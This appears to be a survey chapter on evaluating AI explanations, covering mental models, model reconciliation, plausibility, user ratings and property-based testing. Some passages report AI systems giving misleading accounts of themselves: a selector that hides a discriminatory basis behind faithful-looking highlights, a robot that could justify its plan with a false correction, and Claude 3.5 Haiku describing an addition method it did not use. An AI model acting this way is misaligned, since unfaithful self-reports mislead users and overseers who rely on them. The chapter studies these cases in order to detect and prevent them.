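A person's picture of a model also includes things that were not in any explanation. In *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) distinguish the information in an explanation from the information the reader takes from it. They argue that people understand a system's behaviour much as they understand other people's behaviour, through a causal story with several parts.

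In their example, a self-driving car hits a wall. Debris on its camera made the software misread a 20 km/h sign as 50 km/h. The car drove at 50, hit a bump that it had not detected, left the road and crashed. The story has four parts:

- an internal representation, here the software's reading of the sign as 50 km/h
- the causes of that representation, which are the debris, the camera and the real sign
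- external causes, such as the bump, which contributed to the crash without affecting how the software read the sign
- a contrast, such as what would have happened with a clean camera.

If an explanation leaves out one of these parts, the reader may guess it, often by imagining what a person would have done. Jacovi and colleagues examined a wide range of explanation methods and found that each omitted at least one part. The attribution for the refused loan applicant also gives an incomplete explanation. It assigns −0.16 to missed payments, but doesn't show what caused the model to register a missed payment or which other applicant it is comparing her with. She may conclude that the bank considers her careless, when the record of the missed payment is a clerical error.

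Under one definition, an explanation is successful if it leaves the reader with a coherent mental model, meaning one that further observations of the system do not contradict. A reader who finds a contradiction revises the mental model. The definition deliberately leaves out faithfulness because a completely faithful explanation that people can read is probably unattainable. On this view, faithfulness helps make a mental model coherent but is not strictly necessary.

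The weakness of this definition is that coherence depends on how much the reader observes. The false belief that an algorithm ranked posts by replies was coherent with every pair in the experiment. Jacovi and colleagues accept that someone must decide how long to look for contradictions, and they leave that decision to society or regulators. An engineer who can run the loan model on thousands of applications can search thoroughly, but the applicant sees only one decision, which is consistent with almost any belief about the model.

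A reader may also generalise too far from an explanation. *EXSUM* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022) examines a model that classified film reviews as positive or negative. In one review, the word "memorable" had an attribution of 0.48. A reader might infer that every word more positive than "memorable" gets at least 0.48, but this was true of only 3.1% of such words. For the rule to hold 90% of the time, its range had to stretch from −0.01 to 1, which is too wide to be informative. Even if the attribution for "memorable" is correct, a reader who makes this inference ends up with a false belief. Zhou and colleagues wrote these rules themselves, so the figures don't measure how many readers would make the inference.

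### A faithful highlight that misleads

Readers also make assumptions about how an explanation was produced. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) examines text classifiers in which a selector highlights some of the words and passes only those to a predictor, which makes the decision. Researchers usually accept the highlights as faithful because the predictor has no other input.

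Training does not guarantee that the selector summarises the text and the predictor then weighs the summary, though a reader may well assume this. The selector could instead classify the text itself and encode the result in the position of the highlights, say near the start for a positive review and near the end for a negative one. The predictor's output would then depend on the position of the highlights rather than the words in them. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a Trojan explanation.

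To see whether this was possible in practice, they trained another classifier to predict the decision from the positions of the highlights alone. On a set of film reviews where guessing would give 50% accuracy, it reached 69% with one system's highlights and 54% with another's. The positions therefore carried some information about the decision, but this does not prove that the predictor used it.

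The selector's highlight can also leave out the real basis for its decision. One of their invented reviews calls a film about the history of Iran interesting but complains that it is too short, using the word "disappointed". Suppose the selector classifies the review as negative because it mentions Iran, but highlights only "disappointed". The predictor also classifies the review as negative, based on that word, and anyone who sees the highlight will think the reviewer's disappointment determined the result. A loan model that processes application letters could hide discrimination in the same way if it based its decision on gender but highlighted a missed payment.

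Jacovi and Goldberg propose reordering the steps. The predictor first decides using the whole text, then the selector looks for words that support the decision, and finally the system checks that these words alone lead to the same result. The highlights are then evidence for a decision already made, and readers can only take them that way. They call this aim aligned faithfulness, meaning that the explanation is accurate and the process behind it is the one readers assume. Software can check the process, but finding out what readers assume requires studying them.

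### Writing the person's picture into the mathematics

If a researcher can write down a person's picture precisely enough, a computer can compare it with the system. Researchers in AI planning, who develop programs that find a sequence of actions to reach a goal, call this model reconciliation. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) introduced the method in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* for robots that have to justify their plans. In this work, a "model" describes the starting situation, the goal, and what each action requires, changes and costs.

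Let M_R be the robot's model and M_H the person's picture of it, written in the same form. C(π, M) is the cost of plan π according to model M, and it is infinite if the plan would not work. C*(M) is the cost of the best plan in M. The robot chooses a plan that is optimal in its own model:

C(π, M_R) = C*(M_R)

The plan will puzzle the person if C(π, M_H) is greater than C*(M_H), because she thinks she knows a better one. An explanation is a set of corrections, ε, that brings her picture closer to the robot's model. The explanation is complete if the plan is optimal in the corrected picture:

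C(π, M_H + ε) = C*(M_H + ε)

A minimally complete explanation is the smallest set of corrections that achieves this.

Suppose a robot is searching a damaged building and a commander outside has an old map. Three routes lead to the room where someone is trapped. The commander is wrong about corridors A, B and C.

| Route | Time | Robot's map | Commander's map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through A | 5 minutes | A closed | A open |
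| Through B, then C | 7 minutes | B closed, C open | B open, C closed |
| Through D | 9 minutes | D open | D open |

The robot takes the route through D, the only one that works. On the commander's map, that route looks four minutes slower than the one through A. Once she learns that A is closed, D becomes the best route on her map as well, because she still believes that C is closed. Telling her about A, one of three possible corrections to her map, is therefore a complete explanation.

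It may not stay complete. If the commander later hears that C is open, she will think that the seven-minute route through B and C is available, and the robot's choice will look wrong again. An explanation is monotonic if it remains complete whatever other true corrections she receives:

C(π, M_H + ε′) = C*(M_H + ε′) for every set of true corrections ε′ that contains ε

The smallest monotonic explanation here has two corrections, that A and B are both closed. News about C then makes no difference.

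Chakraborti and colleagues tested how quickly a computer could find such explanations. They simulated people's pictures of the robot's model by deleting random parts of it. In a problem about driving a rover, one or two of ten possible corrections were enough for a complete explanation. In a delivery problem, most explanations needed four or five of the five corrections, so they could leave out very little. The search also slowed sharply as the number of differences grew. For one block-stacking problem, it took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten.

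The single correction produces agreement about one plan, but it does not give the commander a correct picture. She still believes that corridor B is open, and if she sends a rescue team that way, they will find it closed. The explanation was the best possible one by the formula, but the formula covered only whether the robot had chosen the best route.

The corrections also have to be true, which completeness does not ensure. The robot could falsely tell the commander that the route through D takes four minutes. This single correction would also make the plan look optimal, even though she would still think A was open. Chakraborti and colleagues rule this out by allowing only corrections that agree with the robot's model, and they note that without this restriction a robot could deceive people.

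Several sets of true corrections can be equally small. The survey *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that people valued some corrections more than others that were equivalent in theory. If both rubble and a locked door close corridor A, mentioning either is enough to justify the detour, but a commander who has the key would want to hear about both.

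### Tests of reconciliation with people

In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018), a follow-up with the same main title, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues tested the method on people in a simulated search and rescue mission. In the first study, 22 students played the robot and explained its routes by marking corrections on a teammate's faulty map. Participants who weren't told to be brief mostly gave every correction. When asked to give as little information as possible, most gave minimally complete explanations. Participants were more confident that corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient, and many added written notes. Some explanations compared the cost of the route with that of the alternatives.

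In the second study, 27 people played the commander. They saw a route, could ask for an explanation, and judged whether the route was the best or merely workable. Most of those who asked for an explanation judged correctly. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the right answer was "best" whenever the explanation was complete, so someone who simply trusted the robot would have scored perfectly on those maps.

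The study also showed that people do not reason as the method assumes. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, acknowledge that the method treats the person as perfectly rational. A perfectly rational person would never need an explanation of a plan that was optimal on her own map, but participants asked for one about a third of the time. They also seemed to fall into two groups, one that often asked for explanations and one that seldom did.

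The robot can instead adopt a plan that the person already expects, which planning researchers call an explicable plan. In the second study, the robot's own best plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections. Plans that needed no corrections had an average cost of 16, and compromises that needed one correction had an average cost of 8.5. Popowski and colleagues similarly suggest that social media designers could choose ranking algorithms that follow concepts people already have. Matching expectations is not always possible, for example when the commander's map shows a route through a corridor that is closed.

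### When nobody knows the picture

The researchers in these studies knew what was on the commander's map because they had drawn it. Outside an experiment, someone has to estimate the person's mental model, and the optimiser's answer is only as good as that estimate. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) calls it unrealistic to assume that a robot knows this model, since describing all of it would be too much work for the person. Its method uses the person's question and the robot's data to have a language model predict where the person's model differs from the robot's. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025) relies on dialogue and allows for errors in the robot's model as well as the person's.

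Another solution is to give an explanation that works for every picture the person might have. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes such methods. In the corridor example, suppose the robot doesn't know which of the corridors A, B and C the commander is wrong about, so she could have any of eight maps. Telling her that A and B are closed makes D the best route on all of them. However, she may hear things she already knew, and in a large building the list could become very long.

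Knowing what people commonly believe is of limited use when deciding what to explain. In the experiment by Popowski and colleagues, 44% of the people whose algorithm ignored likes, replies and similar counts believed that it used them. Explaining that it didn't would have addressed the most common mistake, but more than half of these people had not made it.

Readers also differ in what they can do with the same explanation. In *XALIGN*, Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues (2026) showed three specialists a display that combined rules with feature attributions for the same model. The specialist without a background in explainable AI found it harder to connect the rules with the attributions. With only one such participant, this is hardly more than an anecdote. But it shows a practical difficulty, since a correction helps only if the reader can relate it to what she already believes.

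*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) argues that explanations should fit the way people already reason about causes, instead of merely exposing a model's mechanics. This may well make explanations easier to understand, but when the model works in a way people would not expect, an explanation that fits their reasoning too closely could confirm a mistaken belief. For example, an explanation based on income and debt will seem natural to a compliance officer who assumes that a lending model weighs only financial facts.

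In some settings, the writer of an explanation cannot ask the reader what she believes. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026) concerns reports for a worker who takes over a task from someone else. The system must write the report before it can question the new worker, and possibly before anyone knows who that will be. It therefore does not model the reader, and instead tries to establish the true state of the task from the previous worker's account and automatic records. A bank that sends refusal notices has a similar problem. It knows each applicant's income and debts, but not what she believes about the model. It could interview past applicants to find the most common misunderstandings, but it would still have to guess which of them the next applicant shares.

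## Ratings of clarity, plausibility and satisfaction

Researchers often ask people to rate explanations. A bank, for example, can ask an applicant what she thought of a refusal notice without knowing what she believes about its model. Researchers call both ratings and prediction tests human evaluation, but a prediction test measures what people can do after reading an explanation, while a rating records their opinion of it. People can call an explanation clear after misunderstanding it, or learn a lot from one they found tedious.

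### Plausible but not faithful

Many ratings measure plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems to people, whether or not it is faithful. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes an explanation that was plausible but not faithful. When asked how it added 36 and 59, Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku described the method taught in schools, which involves carrying the 1. Internally, one part of the network had estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit, and the model had combined the two. The model's explanation is plausible because it matches how people add. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's explanations, but had to develop its own way of doing it.

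A faithful explanation can also look wrong. A map showing that the husky-and-wolf classifier relied on snow would seem like a poor explanation to many people, although it would correctly expose a fault in the model. A bank that chose explanations by plausibility might discard the ones that mention gender, which the compliance officer needs most.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* argues that people cannot judge faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need an explanation. The argument is convincing when applied to people who see only the explanation. If a notice cites a missed payment, even an applicant who has never missed one cannot tell whether the notice misstates the model's reasons or correctly reports that the model relied on a mistake in her record.

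Good decisions do not prove faithfulness either, according to the same paper. Its hypothetical example is a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would soon learn to distrust the model when they saw highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights would not reflect how the model reached its output.

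Jacovi and Goldberg consider pursuing plausibility an ethical issue, because readers want to understand a decision, not to be persuaded that it is correct. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) collected 3,000 human ratings of answers to common-sense questions and found that arguments written by language models changed how plausible people considered an answer, even though people hardly need help with such questions. *From Plausible to Actionable* cites other studies in which people found a model's explanation of its own wrong answer persuasive.

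Researchers also estimate plausibility without ratings, by comparing the words an explanation highlights with those that human annotators marked as relevant. *From Plausible to Actionable* argues that people can have different good reasons for the same judgment, such as whether a post is hate speech, so a low score may only mean that the annotator had another reason in mind. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) concludes that plausibility and measured faithfulness need not improve together, so researchers have to evaluate both.

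### Ratings compared with seven metrics

If formulas could predict people's ratings of explanations, researchers would rarely need to collect them. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) tested whether formulas can do this for 85 counterfactual explanations, which show a changed version of the input that would receive a different output. The explanations came from three datasets, about whether mushrooms are poisonous, people's obesity levels and heart disease.

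The 167 participants rated 12 explanations each, so about 24 people rated each explanation. They answered five questions on a four-point scale: whether the model's classification was accurate, and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. The answers were so closely related that a single factor accounted for 74% of their variation. People seem to have formed one general impression and expressed it five times. Liedeker and colleagues averaged the five answers into a combined score and compared the ratings with seven metrics:

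- Sparsity is the number of features changed.
- Proximity is the total size of the changes.
- Closeness is the distance from the changed input to the nearest cases in the training data.
- Diversity is how unrelated the changed features are to one another.
- The oracle score is high if the model and a second, separately trained model both assign the changed input to the new class with confidence.
- The trust score is high if the changed input is much nearer to real cases of the new class than to those of any other class.
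- Completeness is the share of the importance of the model's top five features that belongs to the changed ones.

Across all 85 explanations, only the trust score correlated significantly with the combined score. The correlation was 0.307, so the trust score accounted for about 9% of the variation. The other six correlations were all between -0.1 and 0.1. The separate datasets gave conflicting results.

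| Dataset | Explanations | Main correlations with ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 30 | −0.38 to −0.64, for metrics including sparsity, proximity, closeness and diversity |
| Obesity | 30 | 0.37 to 0.52, for diversity, trust score and completeness |
| Heart disease | 25 | None significant |

Diversity correlated with lower ratings in one dataset and higher ratings in another, so its effects partly cancel out when the datasets are combined. Liedeker and colleagues infer that people preferred fewer and smaller changes for mushrooms but more comprehensive explanations for obesity. They may have this backwards, because 1 meant "definitely yes" and 4 meant "definitely no" on their scale, and the paper does not mention reversing it before calculating the correlations. If they did not reverse it, the negative correlations mean people preferred larger changes to the mushrooms. In either case,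 no metric predicted ratings in all three datasets.

They also tried all 127 combinations of the seven metrics with five kinds of prediction model. They scored the predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average rating, and negative for worse ones. The best kind of model, a random forest, had a mean R² of −0.47. It did better at predicting satisfaction with the heart disease explanations, where the best combination used three metrics and reached 0.33. Even there, using more than three or four metrics made the predictions worse.

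The sample was too small to rule out a weaker relationship. Within each dataset, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it was 0.5 or more. With only 25 or 30 explanations, a model that uses seven metrics can easily fit chance patterns, which may be why extra metrics did not help. Liedeker and colleagues reply that a metric would need a large correlation to replace human raters, which the study could have detected.

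Individual participants also agreed little with one another, and even the averaged ratings had only modest reliability. Noise in the ratings lowers every correlation with them. If the averages had a reliability of 0.6, for example, a metric that perfectly matched people's true average opinion would still have a correlation of only √0.6, or about 0.77. But some of the disagreement may reflect real differences in what people want from an explanation, in which case no single score can match all of them.

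### Explanations that contain no information

To test whether ratings can reveal a bad explanation, researchers can give people a deliberately uninformative one. Such explanations are called placebic, after a 1978 study by Langer and colleagues in which people accepted uninformative excuses for small inconveniences. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, used them in an experiment on Social Security, the US public pension. Claiming the pension early brings more years of payments but less money each month. The 189 participants saw details of imaginary people, including how long each would live, and had to choose the claiming age that would pay that person the most in total.

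All participants practised on ten scenarios and saw the best ages after each one. A third received no explanation. Another third received placebic explanations, such as that claiming at 70 brings this person the most money in the long run. The rest received actionable explanations, which gave a reason participants could apply to other scenarios, such as that someone with a long lifespan should claim later to get larger monthly payments. Everyone then completed ten more scenarios without explanations, for a bonus that depended on accuracy.

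In the test, participants' choices were wrong by an average of 2.52 years after actionable explanations, 2.87 after none and 3.05 after placebic ones. Actionable explanations were significantly better than placebic ones. Compared with no explanation, they significantly increased the bonus but did not significantly reduce the error (p = 0.07).

Shymanski and colleagues also ran equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out a difference larger than a chosen margin. A p-value below 0.05 means the data rule out such a difference.

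| Measure | Groups compared | Margin | p | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test error | None and placebic | 0.5 years | 0.036 | Yes |
| Bonus, from 0 to 1 | None and placebic | 0.1 | 0.001 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with the AI agent | Placebic and actionable | 0.5 points out of 7 | 0.048 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with the practice | Placebic and actionable | 0.5 points out of 7 | 0.253 | Not shown |
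| Perceived explanatory power | Placebic and actionable | 0.5 points out of 7 | 0.416 | Not shown |

The placebic explanations were thus no more useful than giving no explanation. The study showed that placebic and actionable explanations were equivalent on only one of the three ratings, although the paper's summary says people found them equally satisfying. That rating averaged responses to three statements, two of them about enjoying the agent or working with it, so people may have liked both agents equally without thinking their explanations equally good. For the other two ratings, the study established neither a difference nor equivalence.

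Those two ratings also contained some information about learning. People who made smaller errors were more satisfied with the practice (a correlation of −0.39 with error) and thought the explanations more powerful (−0.32), while satisfaction with the agent was almost unrelated to error (−0.07). But participants saw their errors and bonuses during the test, before they filled in the survey, so they may have judged the practice by their scores. If they did, the ratings add little to the scores. An earlier experiment on chess puzzles by Shymanski and colleagues, reported in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), also found higher scores after actionable explanations and no significant difference in satisfaction.

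In an experiment by Baer and colleagues with artificial heatmaps, participants did not see their test scores. Of those whose heatmaps were only 55% correct, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of those with fully correct heatmaps. Yet the people with 55% correct heatmaps did little better than guessing. Correlations between ratings and accuracy were weak to moderate (0.28 to 0.43) when the heatmaps were fully correct, and mostly near zero otherwise. Ratings are therefore a poor way to detect faulty explanations. Baer and colleagues adapted their questions from the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, a widely used questionnaire, and note that nobody has validated it psychometrically.

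### Preferences that depend on the task

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) warned against choosing explanations based on people's preferences in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, five years before the pension experiment. Their participants looked at photographs of meals and decided whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. A simulated AI that was right 75% of the time gave a recommendation with one of two explanations. One showed four similar meals, and the other listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised.

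Of the 65 people who saw both kinds of explanation, lists of ingredients and examples of similar meals, 63% preferred the AI that listed ingredients and 65% trusted it more. When the AI was right, they did about equally well with either explanation. When the AI was wrong, they answered correctly 63% of the time with the similar meals but only 48% of the time with the ingredients. In this study, choosing the more popular explanation would have made the AI's errors harder to catch.

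The preference also reversed when the task changed. In a separate experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's decision instead of making their own, and 62% preferred the similar meals, although their predictions were equally accurate with both explanations. Participants found the ingredient lists more demanding, and Buçinca and colleagues think this effort explains the reversal. The prediction task forced people to work through the lists. When they made their own decisions, they could skip that work and accept the recommendation, and they may have taken the complicated explanation as a sign of competence.

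This account is speculative, but a third study offers some support. Eleven people made their own decisions while thinking aloud, which probably made them pay more attention to the explanations. Eight of them preferred the similar meals. If effort affects preferences this much, a bank should collect ratings from people doing the job the explanation is meant to support, under normal time pressure.

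### When to ask for an opinion

People know their own reactions to an explanation better than anyone else does, even though they cannot see inside the model. If a bank wants to know whether applicants find its notice confusing or insulting, asking them is the right method. Their answers matter because applicants can throw the notice away, whereas participants in a prediction test have to study the explanation. The test therefore measures what attentive readers can learn, but not how many people will bother to read an explanation. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that preference and trust may predict whether people pay attention, and recommend measuring them alongside performance.

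Ratings also depend on who gives them. *From Plausible to Actionable* points out that technical language in a medical explanation may impress a layperson even when a doctor would notice that the reasoning is wrong. A doctor's rating would be more useful for checking medical content, but only patients can say whether they find the explanation readable.

Acceptability is itself a goal when an explanation recommends a course of action. In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025) asked 20 people to imagine that a lender had refused them a loan and to choose between two sets of changes that would get it approved. They chose the set with the smaller total change, ranked higher by the proximity metric, in only 64% of cases. This figure does not apply to all possible pairs, because the researchers picked pairs on which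 proximity disagreed with another metric. That metric, which weighted each feature by a fixed estimate of how hard it was to change, matched participants' choices even less often, partly because people disagreed about the weights. One participant, for example, would rather have moved from a private-sector job to a government one than asked for a smaller loan.

Choudhury and colleagues then studied 41 people in more detail and developed a model of how each person chooses. It first rules out any change larger than that person would accept. It then picks the option with the lowest personal cost:

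cost = Σ wᵢ |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| / rangeᵢ

Here xᵢ and x′ᵢ are the old and new values of feature i, rangeᵢ is the spread of its possible values, and wᵢ is how hard the person finds that feature to change. Suppose an applicant can either earn €4,000 more, on a scale that spans €100,000, or borrow €3,000 less, on a scale that spans €50,000. With equal weights, the difficulty scores are 0.04 and 0.06, so the model recommends the higher income. If she finds income three times as hard to change, its score rises to 0.12 and the model recommends the smaller loan. The model predicted 84% of people's choices correctly. A computer can calculate these scores, but it first has to learn the weights from the applicant's choices.

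When an explanation has to give an applicant a fair account of a decision, her approval is not enough. In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), its press release on the Dun & Bradstreet case, the Court of Justice of the European Union says that a company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the applicant can understand how it used her data and can challenge the decision. Her rating can help show whether she finds the explanation clear, but not whether it is true or whether she could use it in a challenge.

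A company could even exploit her approval. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) discusses "explanation hacking", in which decision makers pick the counterfactuals that serve their own interests. Suppose the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant had earned more, or if the bank had not recorded a missed payment by mistake. A notice that mentions only income would be accurate and might seem reasonable to her, but she would never learn that she had grounds to complain. Training explanations to win approval could unintentionally produce the same result (see "Training explanations to help a reader"). The bank should therefore use ratings only to choose among explanations that are accurate and include what the applicant needs to challenge the decision.

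## Properties as a link between explanation methods and tasks

Suppose there are 20 explanation methods and 10 tasks. Testing every method on every task would take 200 user studies, and each new method would need ten more. Subhash and colleagues suggest finding out which properties a task needs, then using a computer to check which explanations have them. Properties can thus serve as "an abstraction" between the method and the context in which people use it. With four properties, researchers would need to settle 40 questions with people, one for each pair of property and task. A new method would then need only four calculations before researchers decided whether to test it in a user study.

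The saving shrinks if properties interact. For example, a short explanation may help only if it is also faithful. Researchers would then have to test combinations of properties. If each of the four properties can be high or low, there are 16 combinations, so ten tasks would need 160 tests.

Findings about properties should also be easier to reuse than findings about methods. In a study described on the AI research website AIhub, professional fraud analysts worked with LIME, SHAP and a third attribution method, Tree Interpreter. None of the three improved the analysts' decisions over the baseline. This result is useful to anyone considering one of these methods, but it doesn't show what the explanations lacked, so it is little help in judging a fourth. Subhash and colleagues give an example of knowledge that would carry over to other methods. A scientist who studies a model of protein interactions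 can use her expertise to discard irrelevant features, but she can't recover a relevant one that the explanation omits. She also has time to read a long list. She therefore needs an explanation with few false negatives, but it doesn't have to be compact, whichever method produces it.

The shortcut depends on two assumptions. The first is that the listed properties capture most of what matters to the reader. An attribution that labels its features with database codes has the same faithfulness, robustness and entropy as one that uses plain words, but a loan applicant can read only the second. The other assumption is that findings transfer to other models. If compliance officers need faithful explanations to detect the use of gender in one loan model, they should also need them for other loan models, and preferably for hiring models.

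### Asking people what they need

The easiest way to find out which properties a task needs is to ask people. *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 35 experts on explainable AI and 32 crowd workers, who do small paid jobs online. The paper collected 12 criteria for a good explanation from the literature. These included faithfulness, compactness and stability (another name for robustness), but also several that no standard formula covers, such as translucence, which means making the explanation's limits clear.

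Each expert read about an AI system for investment, lending, hiring, medical diagnosis or predicting reoffending. The experts then imagined using explanations for six purposes: improving the model, judging what it can do, making a decision with its help, adjusting how it behaves, learning about the subject, and auditing the model. They rated the importance of every criterion from 1 to 5 for each purpose. The crowd workers, whom Liao and colleagues chose for their experience of investing, first learned the criteria from examples about film recommendations. They rated only the investment system and did not consider model improvement as a purpose.

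These are some of the average ratings for both groups together:

| Criterion | Judging what the AI can do | Making a decision | Auditing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 4.10 | 4.22 | 4.66 |
| Completeness | 3.45 | 3.34 | 4.28 |
| Translucence | 4.24 | 4.24 | 4.36 |
| Showing the AI's uncertainty | 4.24 | 4.31 | 4.06 |
| Stability | 4.06 | 3.88 | 3.97 |
| Comprehensibility | 4.24 | 4.07 | 3.60 |
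| Compactness | 3.58 | 3.09 | 2.84 |

On this evidence, auditors need a faithful and complete explanation and will tolerate one that is hard to read. People new to a system have nearly the opposite priorities, and one participant explained that leaving out some details might help them.

The experts' ratings did not differ significantly between the five systems, which mildly supports the assumption that findings transfer. But only about seven experts rated each system, so the survey could have missed quite large differences. The evidence that priorities depend on the purpose is also modest. Among the experts, this effect had a p-value of 0.038, and the paper reports the same test statistic for this effect and another one, so at least one of the two is a misprint.

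Experts and crowd workers disagreed about some criteria. Experts rated personalisation 3.14 on average, while crowd workers rated it 3.88. For making decisions, experts rated interactivity highest, at 4.29, while crowd workers gave it 3.81. Researchers who list the needs of their intended users without consulting them may therefore get those needs wrong.

The ratings are also hard to turn into a choice between explanations, because the raters didn't have to give up one criterion to get another. Liao and colleagues suggest using the ratings to inform weights, which would combine a method's scores on the criteria into one score for each purpose. Suppose explanation A scores 0.9 for faithfulness and 0.3 for comprehensibility, while B scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the auditing ratings are used as the weights, A gets 4.66 × 0.9 + 3.60 × 0.3 = 5.27 and B gets 4.66 × 0.5 + 3.60 × 0.9 = 5.57. The auditor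 would receive B, although faithfulness is her first priority and B is much less faithful. The ratings don't show that she would trade faithfulness for comprehensibility at the rate these weights imply. Liao and colleagues also advise caution about the numbers and note that opinions may not match behaviour.

A bank could optimise all four families of formulas and still miss two of the three properties that people in this survey most wanted. Across all purposes, translucence and showing uncertainty had the second and third highest averages, just behind faithfulness, but neither belongs to any of the four families. Liao and colleagues also knew of no established way to measure how well an explanation conveys uncertainty.

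### Trying explanations on a simulated user

Nofshin and colleagues studied how well people perform a task rather than what they say they need. In their procedure, XAIsim2real, researchers first run a user study with a simple program in place of people, then repeat the promising comparisons with people. The term "sim2real" comes from fields such as robotics, where engineers use cheap simulations to prepare for expensive work on physical machines.

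The simulation has six components:

1. An AI function to explain. Nofshin and colleagues wrote their own, so they knew how each feature affected the output.
2. A task, which determines what information the user receives and what the right answer is.
3. Properties with formulas. Faithfulness is the error when someone uses the explanation to reproduce the function near the input. Robustness is the largest change in the explanation relative to the change in the input. Complexity is the number of attributions that are not zero, and an explanation with few of them is called sparse.
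4. Explanations that are optimal, or nearly so, for chosen properties. There were four types: faithful, sparse, robust, and both sparse and robust.
5. A memory model, which represents what the user takes in. It rounds each number to one significant figure, multiplies every feature's value by its attribution and adds up the results. For a user with little time, it does this with only the two largest attributions.
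6. A learning model, which represents how the user works out what to do. This is a decision tree fitted to ten examples with their correct answers.

The decision tree has a depth of at most two, so it reaches each answer after no more than two yes-or-no tests. For example, it might test whether the weighted sum is above zero and then whether one of the features is above 40. The tree only has to respond to differences between explanations roughly as people do, and Nofshin and colleagues don't claim that people think the way it works. When they replaced it with a small neural network, the ranking of the explanations stayed mostly the same.

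The study covered three tasks: forward simulation, counterfactual simulation and a search for forbidden features. In the last, which is the compliance officer's job, the user has to say whether the AI used a feature that the rules prohibit. Each task used a function designed to force a trade-off between properties.

- For forward simulation, the output depends on one feature at a time, and another feature determines which one. A short explanation can therefore be enough.
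- For forbidden features, the output depends on many features, several of which have weights as small as 0.1. A sparse explanation keeps the two largest and reports zero for the rest, including any forbidden feature with a small weight.
- For counterfactual simulation, each feature contributes a straight line plus a wave, wx + 5 sin(20x), where w is the slope of the line. A faithful explanation follows the wave, while a robust one gives the slope of the line.

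The first version of the paper (June 2024) gives the simulated user's accuracy on the first two tasks. In that version, "box function" refers to the function with one relevant feature at a time, and "piecewise function" refers to the one with many small weights.

| Task and function | User's time | Faithful | Sparse | Robust | Sparse and robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation, box | Unlimited | 92% | 88% | 67% | 67% |
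| Forward simulation, box | Limited | 69% | 88% | 67% | 67% |
| Forward simulation, piecewise | Unlimited | 99% | 51% | 54% | 54% |
| Forward simulation, piecewise | Limited | 51% | 51% | 54% | 54% |
| Forbidden features, piecewise | Either | 94% | 53% | 56% | 56% |

A user in a hurry does best with a sparse explanation for the box function, but none of the explanations helps the same user do the same task with the piecewise function. Even in the simulation, then, the claim that forward simulation under time pressure needs sparse explanations depends on the function as well as the task. A bank would need to know which of the two functions its loan model resembles before applying the finding. The first version also reports that most of the combinations Nofshin and colleagues tried did not favour any property. They chose these two functions because they produced clear differences.

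### The same study with people

To test the predictions on people, Nofshin and colleagues turned the tasks into a story about medical care for aliens, adapted from the experiments by Lage and colleagues. They didn't mention AI, and presented the attributions as advice from an "alien researcher". In the forbidden-features task, participants had to decide whether a doctor had used an alien's glow to make a diagnosis, which a new law prohibited. Participants practised on ten cases with the answers and then did 30 more without them. In one condition, clocks showed the time left and a suggested time for each alien, about 13 seconds in one example.

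The 30 test cases were selected using the simulation. In ten, the simulated user had done equally well with every type of explanation. In another ten, it had answered correctly with the type that worked best for it overall, and in the last ten it had answered wrongly with that type. With this selection, the test could fairly have shown the predictions to be wrong, but people's scores don't show how they would do on ordinary cases.

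The first version of the study had only eight people for each type of explanation, and the margins of error often overlapped. For the revised version, published in September 2024, Nofshin and colleagues recruited 287 people, of whom 156 passed the checks, leaving a median of 10 in each condition. The simulation had predicted 17 differences between types of explanation. Seven were statistically significant among all participants, and 13 among the top-scoring half. As predicted, faithful explanations suited the search for forbidden features, and robust ones suited counterfactual simulation.

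The ten predictions that failed among all participants are not strong evidence against the simulation. A comparison between two groups of ten has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 1.3 times the typical spread between people. In the heatmap experiment by Baer and colleagues, even the gap between fully correct explanations and the worst ones was 0.87 times the spread.

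The 13 successes among the better half need more caution, because Nofshin and colleagues selected these people by the same outcome they were measuring. Suppose two groups are identical and a researcher compares the better half of each. Discarding the low scores leaves each half less spread out than a random sample, so an ordinary test understates the uncertainty. If scores follow a bell curve and the groups are large, a test that should give a false alarm 5% of the time gives one about 15% of the time. That would produce two or three false alarms in 17 comparisons, which probably doesn't account for all 13 successes but does mean the count overstates the evidence.

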